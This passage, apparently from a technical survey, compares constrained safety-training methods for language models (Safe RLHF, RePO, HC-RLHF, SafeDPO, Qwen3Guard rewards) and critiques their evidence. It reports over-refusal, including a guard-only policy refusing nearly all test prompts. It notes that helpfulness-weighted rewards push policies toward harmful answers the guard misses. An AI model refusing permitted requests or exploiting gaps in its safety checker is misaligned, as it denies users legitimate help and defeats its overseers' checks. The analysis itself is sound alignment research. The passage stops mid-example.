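The Safe RLHF paper tested seven values of ν, the fixed weight on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less made the policy more helpful but less harmless, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still beat them.

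Safe RLHF's explanation is that a fixed weight can't adjust as the policy becomes safer. This makes sense for a cost model because its scores can fall below zero. Suppose one harmless answer has a cost of −5 and a vaguer, more cautious one has a cost of −8. With a fixed weight of 2, the cautious answer earns 6 extra points, even though both are harmless. Safe RLHF lowers the weight once the average cost is within the limit, which reduces the incentive to become even more cautious.

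But the theory supports adaptive weights less than this suggests. If λ settles at 1.4 by the end of training, then in the idealised problem the best policy under the constraint is also a best policy for a fixed weight of 1.4. The multiplier is mainly a way to find the right weight, and any further advantage must come from how the weight changes during training. The most useful comparison would have been a run with the weight fixed at the value where λ settled, but none of the seven runs did this.

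A finer grid might not have closed the gap, since Dai and colleagues drew a curve through the fixed-weight results and placed Safe RLHF beyond it. But another reason to doubt the comparison is that their formula for the fixed-weight reward doesn't divide by 1 + ν. If the code didn't either, a weight of 100 made the reward signal much larger while the KL penalty stayed the same, so the policies with high weights could drift much further from Alpaca. Their poor results could then be due to the scale of the reward rather than the balance between reward and cost.

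GPT-4's instructions also mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. Under the harmlessness instructions, an answer that is already safe should "try to bring more helpful information". A curt refusal could therefore lose on harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which puts policies trained with a high weight at a disadvantage. The helpfulness instructions favoured answers that followed the user's request, with no exception for harmful requests.

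Finally, the comparison comes from one 7B model from 2023, with apparently one run per weight. The evaluation prompts came largely from safety categories, so the comparison can't show which method causes less over-refusal. The result is a reason to try an adaptive weight on a current model, but not to assume it will work better than a fixed one.

Newer work by Nguyen and colleagues shows that fixed weights can do well but need tuning. Their method is a variant of DPO with a fixed penalty for harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they tried eight penalties from 5 to 50. Small penalties barely improved safety, 30 gave the best balance, and from 40 upward both helpfulness and harmlessness got worse. With tuned settings, their method beat Safe RLHF on both measures on both of their models. This is evidence that a fixed weight can also balance the two goals, though the training methods differ in other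 ways and the team may have tuned its own more carefully.

In a related experiment, Tran and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with DPO, first for helpfulness and then for safety, and varied the weight on safety in the second stage. Higher weights made the model safer on adult content but often less helpful. They also made words such as "Unfortunately" more likely at the start of an answer, even when the prompt was a string of random words. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples whose answers began with such words didn't help. Some of the refusals caused by a high safety weight therefore seem unrelated to the request.

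When the team subtracted an estimate of this bias during generation, the helpfulness win rate against the starting model rose from 59% to 67%, and the model stayed about as safe. An adaptive weight might limit the bias by decreasing once the policy is safe enough, but nobody in these studies tested that.

Pandit and colleagues prefer a fixed penalty for a different reason. They argue that the usual guarantees for the Lagrangian method hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of a large model's successive versions isn't feasible. The final policy may therefore fall short of those guarantees, for example if training stops just after λ has fallen and harmful answers are becoming more common again. A developer can reduce this risk by saving several versions near the end of training and testing each one.

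An adaptive multiplier still needs tuning. Instead of a weight, the developer has to choose a cost limit, a starting value and a learning rate, and Dai and colleagues changed all three between rounds. A limit is easier to interpret than a weight because the cost scale has a meaningful zero, but the average cost doesn't show what share of answers are harmful. In Peng and colleagues' Llama run, the average was −6.92, far below zero, yet the cost model classified 23% of the answers as harmful.

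For a developer that already has a cost model and can do only one or two training runs, the adaptive method is probably better because it searches for a workable weight during training. A developer that can do more runs should also try a fixed weight close to where λ settled, with the reward scaled in the same way, and compare the two policies on both harmless and harmful prompts. If they perform equally well, the fixed weight is preferable because it is simpler and has fewer settings to get wrong.

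## Tightening or simplifying the safety constraint

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose a policy gives two answers, with costs of +4 and −6. The average is −1, which meets a limit of zero, although the first answer is harmful. Once the average is within the limit, λ falls and so does the penalty on the harmful answer. Extra caution in one answer also leaves room for more harm in the other. If the second answer's cost dropped to −10, the first answer's cost could rise to +10 and the policy would still meet the limit.

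Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". To show it happens in practice, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Further training under a limit on average cost didn't make it safer.

Later methods either replace the average with something stricter or simplify the training. All still depend on judgements of harm, either from a cost model or from the labels and comparisons in the training data.

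### Penalising each violation

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), sets negative costs to zero before averaging:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y), 0)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

| Costs of two answers | Average cost | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| +4 and −6 | −1 | 2 |
| +4 and −20 | −8 | 2 |
| −1 and −1 | −1 | 0 |

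However harmless the second answer is, the first one's violation still counts.

In each batch, the algorithm separates the answers by the sign of their cost. Harmless answers get an ordinary PPO update for helpfulness alone, while harmful ones get the Safe RLHF update, which weighs reward against cost. Peng and colleagues separate the answers by cost rather than by advantage because an answer can be less harmful than expected and still be harmful.

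The weight λ also changes differently. After each batch, it grows in proportion to the average violation, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls.

These changes could affect over-refusal in opposite ways. Making a harmless answer more cautious no longer increases its reward, which removes one incentive to refuse. But false alarms now count in full. If the cost model wrongly gives +1 to a useful answer about medication, no other answer can offset it, and the penalty on such answers keeps growing until λ reaches its maximum. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how often the cost model raises false alarms on sensitive subjects. The main experiments don't measure over-refusal.

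They do show a large gain in safety:

| Starting model | Method | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

GPT-4 played no part in the training, so its verdicts are the better evidence. They put RePO more than 20 points ahead on both models. The Llama comparison is the fairer one because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves. But RePO reached a much lower average cost on Llama than Safe RLHF did, −12.43 against −6.92, so a Safe RLHF run with a stricter limit might have narrowed the gap.

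In theory, RePO's objective is equivalent to forbidding every answer with a positive cost. This holds only if λ can grow without bound, because a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. If λ is capped, RePO strongly discourages violations but guarantees nothing about any single answer. RePO also applies no penalty to a harmful answer if the cost model gives it a negative score, such as −2.

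### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues drop the changing multiplier. Their method, Certifiable Safe-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0)$$

where J_R is the average reward, J_C is how far the average cost exceeds the limit, and λ is a constant, 20 in their listed settings. The penalty applies only while a batch is over the limit.

Pandit and colleagues' method looks similar to RePO, but it averages the costs before setting negative values to zero, so two answers with costs of +4 and −6 give a penalty of zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and argue that enforcing it for each answer would mean optimising against the worst case, which is brittle. RePO's results suggest a compromise, which is to average the violations of individual answers.

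Their cost model is a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counting as safe. The bounded range limits how much one harmless answer can offset, but a policy could still meet an average limit of 0.5 if half of its answers were harmful and scored 1, as long as the other half scored 0.

The listed settings give the threshold as −0.4 or −0.5, probably because they use a different sign convention. If the threshold were really negative, the average could never fall below it, so the penalty would never switch off and the method would just apply a fixed weight of 20. The code is worth checking before reusing the method.

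The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the exact optimum of this objective. If rewards never exceed R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the policy that maximizes the objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the original constraint, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof also requires the constrained policy's average reward to be at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the required λ doubles.

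Even then, the bound can be trivial. If rewards run from 0 to 10, a λ of 20 allows an excess of 10/20 = 0.5. A limit of 0.5 then guarantees only that the average score is at most 1, which is true of every policy. Pandit and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't use R_max and that a moderate λ works well enough, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

They tested the new objective and the new classifier separately and together. Human evaluators judged the answers:

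| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

On JailbreakBench, the fixed penalty alone adds 10.5 points of safety and the classifier alone adds 14, but together they add 34.5. Part of the reason may be that the two runs with only one change used settings that didn't suit the scale of their scores. A penalty weight that suits scores between 0 and 1 may be far too large for Safe RLHF's unbounded costs, and a multiplier with a limit of zero would keep rising if the scores can't go below zero.

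The fixed weight also needs tuning. When λ varied between 3 and 10 during training, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained harmful. With λ fixed at 30, every answer in the test scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

In a direct comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred Certifiable Safe-RLHF's answer to Safe RLHF's by 677 to 455 on harmlessness and by 602 to 503 on helpfulness, with the rest tied. The advantage is real but smaller than it appears from the table.

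Pandit and colleagues also ran both policies on XSTest. According to the column headings, Safe RLHF's policy correctly answered 221 of the 250 harmless prompts and the new one 225, which would mean they refused about 12% and 10%. But the same columns also include the cost models' ratings, which measure only whether an answer is safe. If the human evaluators also rated only safety, they would have counted a polite refusal of a harmless prompt as correct, and these numbers would not measure over-refusal.

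### Testing the model before returning it

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from training batches, and that estimate may be too low for new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a statistical test. The method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Set some prompts aside and train on the rest, with a stricter constraint than the real one. The training constraint adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
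2. Let the trained policy answer the prompts set aside, and score those answers with the cost model.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the policy. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and let the developer decide whether to go back to the starting model.

For m test answers with average cost C̄ and standard deviation s, the bound is

$$U = \bar{C} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

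Here δ is the accepted risk of error, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution, about 1.3 when δ is 10%.

Suppose a cost model scores half of a policy's answers +4 and half −6, and the limit on average cost is zero. With 30 test answers, the bound is −1 + 1.22 = 0.22, so the method returns nothing. With 400 answers, it is −1 + 0.32 = −0.68, so the policy passes. The larger test gives enough evidence that the average is below zero, but half of the answers are still harmful.

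With a δ of 10%, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a policy whose true average cost is over the limit. This guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the test is large enough for the average to be roughly normally distributed. It doesn't cover individual answers or new kinds of attack, and it weakens if the developer keeps retraining and retesting on the same prompts until a policy passes.

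HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set zero as the border between harmless and harmful. A certificate that the average cost is below zero therefore doesn't show that the average is on the harmless side of that border. Training on the labels as well would fix this.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a δ of 10%, the method never returned a policy over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 straight successes would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials never showed the method rejecting a bad policy.

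A second experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF met the first three. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 100 prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF's answer on harmlessness in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%; on helpfulness the split was 55% to 30%. The stricter training constraint could account for much of the safety gain. A developer could get the same effect from Safe RLHF by setting a lower limit, but would not have HC-RLHF's test.

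The test is useful even without the rest of the method. A developer can apply it to the share of harmful answers instead of the average cost, so that harmless answers can't offset harmful ones. If a guard flags none of 150 answers to fresh prompts, the developer can be 90% confident that it would flag no more than about 1.5% of answers to similar prompts, though the guard can still miss some harmful answers.

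### Limiting the worst answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new policy's full distribution of costs with the starting model's. Ideally, when each model's answers are ranked from least to most harmful, the new policy's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any rank. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

The method, called RAD, uses a looser condition that gradient training can handle:

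$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_0(q) - Q_\theta(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \ge \kappa$$

Q₀(q) is the starting model's cost at rank q, and Q_θ(q) is the new policy's cost at the same rank. Ranks run from 0 for the least harmful answer to 1 for the most harmful. The weight w(q) sets how much each rank matters, and κ is the required improvement, which is 10 in the experiments.

With equal weights, this condition also has an offsetting problem, because it can hold even when some costs rise. Suppose the starting model's two answers cost −6 and +4, and the new policy's cost −30 and +10. The first cost falls by 24, and the second rises by 6 but counts as zero, so the average improvement is 12 and the condition holds. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee requires that no rank get worse, and report that such worsening usually approaches zero near the end of training.

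Weighting the worst answers more heavily avoids most of this. One version uses CVaR, which counts only the most harmful share of answers. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model passed 97% of this version's answers, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for RAD with equal weights. The reward model scored the CVaR version as somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF.

On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. Those figures varied by 7 or 8 points between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. An exponential weighting did better, with 28.0% judged less harmful and 19.9% more harmful. The idea is sensible, but the measured gain over Safe RLHF is small. This cost model was also trained only on comparisons, so its zero is no better anchored than HC-RLHF's.

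A stricter proposal requires every policy used during training to meet the constraints, including those used only to explore. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a method for doing this under several harm limits at once. The requirement makes sense if people, such as live users, supply the feedback, because they read the harmful answers. If a cost model does all the scoring, nobody sees the harmful answers produced during training.

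### Constrained training without reinforcement learning

DPO takes less compute and is more stable than PPO, but standard DPO learns from one preference label per pair of answers. To add a safety constraint, a developer has to change which answer is labeled as better.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, do this with separate reward and cost models. For a fixed λ, the ideal policy has an exact formula:

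$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

DPO would optimize for this if people's choices were based on the reward R − λC. So Liu and colleagues score both answers in each pair with R − λC and sample a new preference based on the difference between the scores.

Take the user from the toy example who wants to get into an ex-partner's email account. Suppose the answer with break-in instructions has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and the safe and useful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2:

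| λ | Score of the instructions | Score of the safe answer | Chance that the safe answer becomes the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 98% |

After a full DPO run on the new labels, the developer samples answers from the trained policy, measures their average cost and raises or lowers λ for the next run. After the last run, the developer keeps the policy with the highest reward among those within the cost limit. Like Safe RLHF, this is a primal-dual method that alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, but here each policy step is a whole training run. Constrained DPO therefore samples from the policy only between runs.

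Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 15,000 BeaverTails pairs, using a single 40-gigabyte GPU. The table gives averages over five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts:

| Model | Reward | Cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
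| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

They call the last policy optimal because it has the highest reward among policies with an average cost below zero. But its costs vary so widely that, if they are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of its answers have a positive cost, compared with about 22% for λ = 1 and 13% for Beaver-v1. Limiting only the average cost therefore led them to select a policy that is probably harmful about half the time on these prompts. Beaver-v1 also started from a different model, so its lower reward can't be attributed to the training method alone.

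Wachi, Tran and colleagues use the fact that a policy trained for reward can serve as the starting point for safety training. The formula above splits into two factors:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \propto \underbrace{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{policy trained for helpfulness}} \times\; e^{-\lambda C(x,y)/\beta}$$

SACPO starts with a DPO run on helpfulness comparisons, which gives the first factor. A second run, on harmlessness comparisons and starting from the resulting policy, adds the other factor. Because SACPO can work directly from the two sets of comparisons, a developer needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. The developer still has to choose λ, but can tune it by repeating only the second run.

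SACPO had mixed results in tests by Peng and colleagues. On Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 judged 59.5% of SACPO's answers safe, compared with 51.2% for Safe RLHF. On Llama 3.2 3B, the figure was 25.0%, barely above the starting model's 22.0%, although helpfulness improved a lot. The balance between SACPO's two stages probably needs tuning for each model.

SafeDPO is simpler still. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, argue that under mild assumptions a hard safety constraint reduces to a reordering of the preference data. The developer needs ordinary comparisons and a label for each answer saying whether it is safe:

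| Preferred answer | Other answer | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the order |
| Safe | Harmful | Keeps the order and adds a margin |
| Harmful | Safe | Swaps the two and adds a margin |

In the email example, annotators might prefer the break-in instructions because they are more complete. SafeDPO reverses that preference because the instructions are harmful and the other answer isn't, regardless of how much more helpful the instructions were. Training then makes the safe answer more likely.

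The swap rule leaves pairs in their original order when both answers are harmful. If these pairs stay in the training data, the policy learns to prefer the more helpful harmful answer, so a developer should check how the code handles these pairs.

The loss for a mixed pair is −log σ(m − Δ), where m is the usual DPO difference in implicit reward between the better and worse answers, so the policy has to favour the safe answer by an extra Δ before the loss becomes small. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the extra margin Δ is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the constrained objective.

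The conference slides for *SafeDPO* report nearly 100% safety, "at the cost of conservativeness", and include an evaluation on XSTest. The trade-off is unsurprising because refusals count as safe, so any swap involving a refusal makes it the preferred answer and trains the policy to favor refusing. Adding pairs in which the worse answer needlessly refuses a harmless prompt should help, since both answers are safe and SafeDPO keeps their order.

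Constrained DPO, SACPO and SafeDPO all share DPO's main weakness of training only on answers collected beforehand.

### Images and inference time

Safe RLHF-V applies the constrained approach to models that take images as well as text, using reward and cost models that judge the answer in light of the image. A developer can also balance reward against cost while the model generates an answer, without changing its weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this by adjusting the decoding. Pandit and colleagues use a cruder method, sampling ten answers and returning the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the limit. Because this scores each answer separately, a harmless one can't offset a harmful one. On 80 prompts, an expert rated 76 of the answers selected from Certifiable Safe-RLHF's policy as safe, compared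 with 49 from Safe RLHF's. However, the model must generate ten answers for every request. Picking the most helpful answer that passes also favours harmful answers the cost model has missed, as in rejection sampling.

### What each method needs

For a developer who already trains with reinforcement learning, RePO's change seems the most worthwhile. It needs no extra models, directly addresses the offsetting problem, and shows the clearest gain when scored by a judge that wasn't used in training. The developer could sensibly add HC-RLHF's held-out test, applied to the share of flagged answers. SafeDPO is the easiest option for a developer who lacks the resources for reinforcement learning, as long as the data includes enough harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

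Over-refusal is the biggest gap in this evidence. In the table, "no" means that the experiments described here didn't measure it.

| Method | Models needed besides the policy | Sampling | Training runs | Reported benefit | Over-refusal measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePO | Reward and cost models | During training | One | 68.6% safe by GPT-4, against 45.9% for Safe RLHF (Llama 3.2 3B) | No |
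| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | Reward model and harm classifier | During training | One for each λ tried | 91.5% safe on JailbreakBench, against 57.0% for Safe RLHF | Unclear: XSTest, but perhaps only for safety |
| HC-RLHF | Reward and cost models | During training and for the final test | One, or more if the test fails | Met five cost limits out of five, against three for Safe RLHF | No |
| RAD (CVaR version) | Reward and cost models | During training | One | 97% safe by the cost model, against 93% for Safe RLHF | No |
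| Constrained DPO | Reward and cost models | Between runs | One for each λ tried | Reward of 4.26, against 0.39 for Beaver-v1, with average cost just within the limit | No |
| SACPO | None | None | Two | 59.5% safe by GPT-4, against 51.2% for Safe RLHF (Alpaca-7B), but worse on Llama 3.2 3B | No |
| SafeDPO | None, but needs safety labels | None | One | Nearly 100% safe | Yes, on XSTest; the slides report more conservative answers |

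## Turning a classifier's verdict into a reward

A safety classifier gives a label or a probability, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. How the developer converts one into the other affects whether the policy learns anything from a prompt and whether it learns to refuse or to help safely.

### Four ways to score an answer

Let p be the guard's probability that an answer is harmful, and h a helpfulness score from a reward model. The simplest reward is a yes-or-no verdict:

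$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Using the probability itself keeps more of the guard's information:

$$r = 1 - p$$

This kind of score works at large scale. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek collected answers labeled safe or unsafe for 106,000 prompts, trained its own safety reward model to tell them apart, and used the model's score for the whole response, including the reasoning, as the reward.

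Neither formula measures helpfulness. A weighted sum adds it, with w as the weight on safety:

$$r = h + w(1 - p)$$

A cap lets safety override helpfulness instead. If the guard flags the answer, the reward can't rise above a low value c:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(c, h) & \text{if } p \ge 0.5 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table applies all four to the example of the user who wants to get into an ex-partner's email account. The helpfulness scores come from the earlier toy example, the guard's probabilities are invented, and w = 1 and c = −1.

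| Answer | h | p | Yes or no | Probability | Weighted sum | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in instructions | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.93 | −1 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.1 |
| Safe and useful | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.5 |

The yes-or-no reward still gives the refusal and the safe, useful answer the same score. The probability reward ranks the refusal higher, because a guard often assigns its highest probability of safety to a plain refusal. The weighted sum and the cap both rank the safe, useful answer first.

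With the cap, the developer also doesn't have to search for a good weight, but every flagged answer earns about the same reward, however severe the harm. And if the guard misses the break-in instructions, they earn 0.9, more than either harmless answer. Under the yes-or-no reward, they would only tie with the harmless answers. Any reward that includes helpfulness therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to produce harmful answers that the guard misses.

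*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer cap for harmless prompts. A reward model scores safety, utility and honesty, and the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three. A needless refusal with scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.7 gets a reward of 0.6. A harmful answer with scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 has the same average but gets only 0.1.

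### When all eight answers earn the same

A group of answers with equal rewards gives GRPO no learning signal, because no answer scores above or below the group's average. With a yes-or-no reward, this happens whenever the guard passes all eight answers or flags all eight.

If the policy answers a prompt safely with probability q, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and harmful answers is

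$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

| Share of answers that are safe | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group | 15% | 57% | 99% | 57% | 8% |

The fading signal at the right of the table does little harm because the policy is already safe there. The fading signal at the left is the bigger problem. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models with a yes-or-no safety reward, half of the groups were entirely unsafe. For those groups, only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) still affect training. An entropy bonus rewards safe and harmful variety alike, and on difficult prompts the harmful answers stayed common and became more diverse.

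Their remedy is to train the policy directly on a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, alongside GRPO. In one comparison, adding the reference answers raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%, but it also raised the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 10.2% to 14.4%. The team then reduced these refusals with other changes.

A probability helps in a different way, because answers with the same verdict can still earn different rewards. In this invented group, the guard passes all eight:

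| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Advantage, yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage, probability | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.03 | −0.73 | −2.35 |

Training now discourages answer 8, which the guard rated safe, but without full confidence. If answer 8 is close to harmful, that is what we want. If it is a useful answer on a sensitive subject and answer 1 is a flat refusal, the extra signal pushes the policy toward refusing.

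When Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, a yes-or-no reward gave no signal in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, because all eight rewards were equal. Using the same judge's probability as the reward only reduced the share to 70–75%, presumably because the judge often gave all eight answers the same extreme score.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be exactly the same if every probability of harm in the table were a tenth as large. Differences of a hundredth or less, which may be pure noise in the guard, would then steer the policy as strongly as real differences in harm.

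The division can also cancel the weight on safety. If the reward for a harmful prompt contains only the safety score, multiplying that score by five makes both the differences and the standard deviation five times larger, so the advantages don't change. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, which rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the policy ended no safer than with ordinary GRPO. In a weighted sum, w still affects the balance between helpfulness and safety within a group, but it can't make harmful prompts count for more than harmless ones.

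One solution is to leave out the division, as *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) does. But in Han's runs without a safety constraint, the policy gave harmful answers to 13.1% of held-out adversarial prompts without the division and 8.9% with it. This was probably just because smaller advantages at the same learning rate meant less training, so a developer who drops the division should retune the learning rate. Han got his best results by standardising each score separately and then applying the weights.

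### Qwen3Guard as the reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares a reward for safety alone with one that also covers helpfulness and refusals. The policy, Qwen3-4B, can answer directly or write out its thinking first. The team trained it with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). Like GRPO, GSPO compares answers within a group, but it limits each update based on the probability of the whole answer instead of each token.

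The training prompts were all harmful requests from WildJailbreak, some stated plainly and others disguised with jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B first wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team kept only the prompts that got both safe and unsafe answers. This left 13,700 prompts for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers.

The filter avoids wasting compute on groups with no signal, but it removes many of the hardest prompts. If the model answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, the prompt has only a 34% chance of staying. The filter is also based only on the starting model, so more groups will become uniform as the policy gets safer.

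For a prompt x, thinking t and answer y, the guard-only reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the guard labels both } t \text{ and } y \text{ safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A "controversial" label counted as not safe. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score W from a separate reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, W) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, W) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

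Qwen3Guard-4B supplied the safety and refusal labels. The hybrid reward formula doesn't make clear whether "controversial" counts as unsafe, so anyone who copies it has to decide.

In group-based training, the hybrid reward can still separate eight safe answers by helpfulness, so the policy keeps learning after it has stopped giving harmful ones. When all eight answers are harmful, they will usually all earn −10, which is another reason for the filter.

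The team tested the policies on WildJailbreak's evaluation set and kept Qwen3Guard out of the scoring. Two other models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals. All figures are percentages:

| Mode | Policy | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Qwen3-4B | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Direct | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
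| Direct | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Thinking | Qwen3-4B | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

The guard-only policy refused nearly everything in the test. The hybrid policy, which Alibaba released as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, was much safer than the starting model and refused less often. It also won more comparisons on Arena-Hard's general requests.

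The two safety judges agree closely about the guard-only policy but are 12 to 14 points apart on the hybrid one. Refusals are easier to judge than answers that engage with a harmful request without helping. In direct mode, Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of the hybrid policy's answers unsafe, while WildGuard rated 1.9% unsafe. Qwen3-235B is not an independent judge, because the team also used a version of it to label Qwen3Guard's training data. That connection should, if anything, have made it agree with the training reward, so its higher unsafe rate deserves attention. The safety rate of "over 97%" is therefore the optimistic reading of this experiment.

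The effects on other abilities were mostly small. The columns show scores in mathematics (AIME 2025), coding (LiveCodeBench) and science questions (GPQA), in per cent:

| Mode | Policy | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct | Guard-only | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct | Hybrid | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking | Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
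| Thinking | Guard-only | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The 4.7-point drop on GPQA in thinking mode is the most worrying. It is larger than the gain on Arena-Hard, and the guard-only policy also scored lower on the same test.

### What the refusal rates mean

If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only policy must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless test prompts in direct mode and at least 104 in thinking mode.

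The hybrid policy's 5.3% is about 117 refusals. Nine in ten prompts are harmful, so this rate mostly reflects how the policy handles harmful requests, which it rarely refuses, and gives little information about over-refusal. If the policy refused harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate, it refused about 11 harmless ones, but the total is consistent with any number from 0 to 117. Over-refusal is better measured on harmless prompts alone, and *Safety for Whom?* does this by counting refusals only on XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

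A low refusal rate on harmful prompts can be a good result. By WildGuard's labels, at least 92.8% of the hybrid policy's direct answers were both safe and not refusals, if the two rates cover the same prompts. Many of these answers may explain a risk or offer a legal alternative, but any harmful answers that WildGuard missed would also be counted among them.

### Should refusing a harmful request cost anything?

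Suppose the helpfulness model gives the break-in instructions 3, a polite refusal −1, and the safe and useful answer 2. These scores are invented, but the rewards follow from Qwen's formula:

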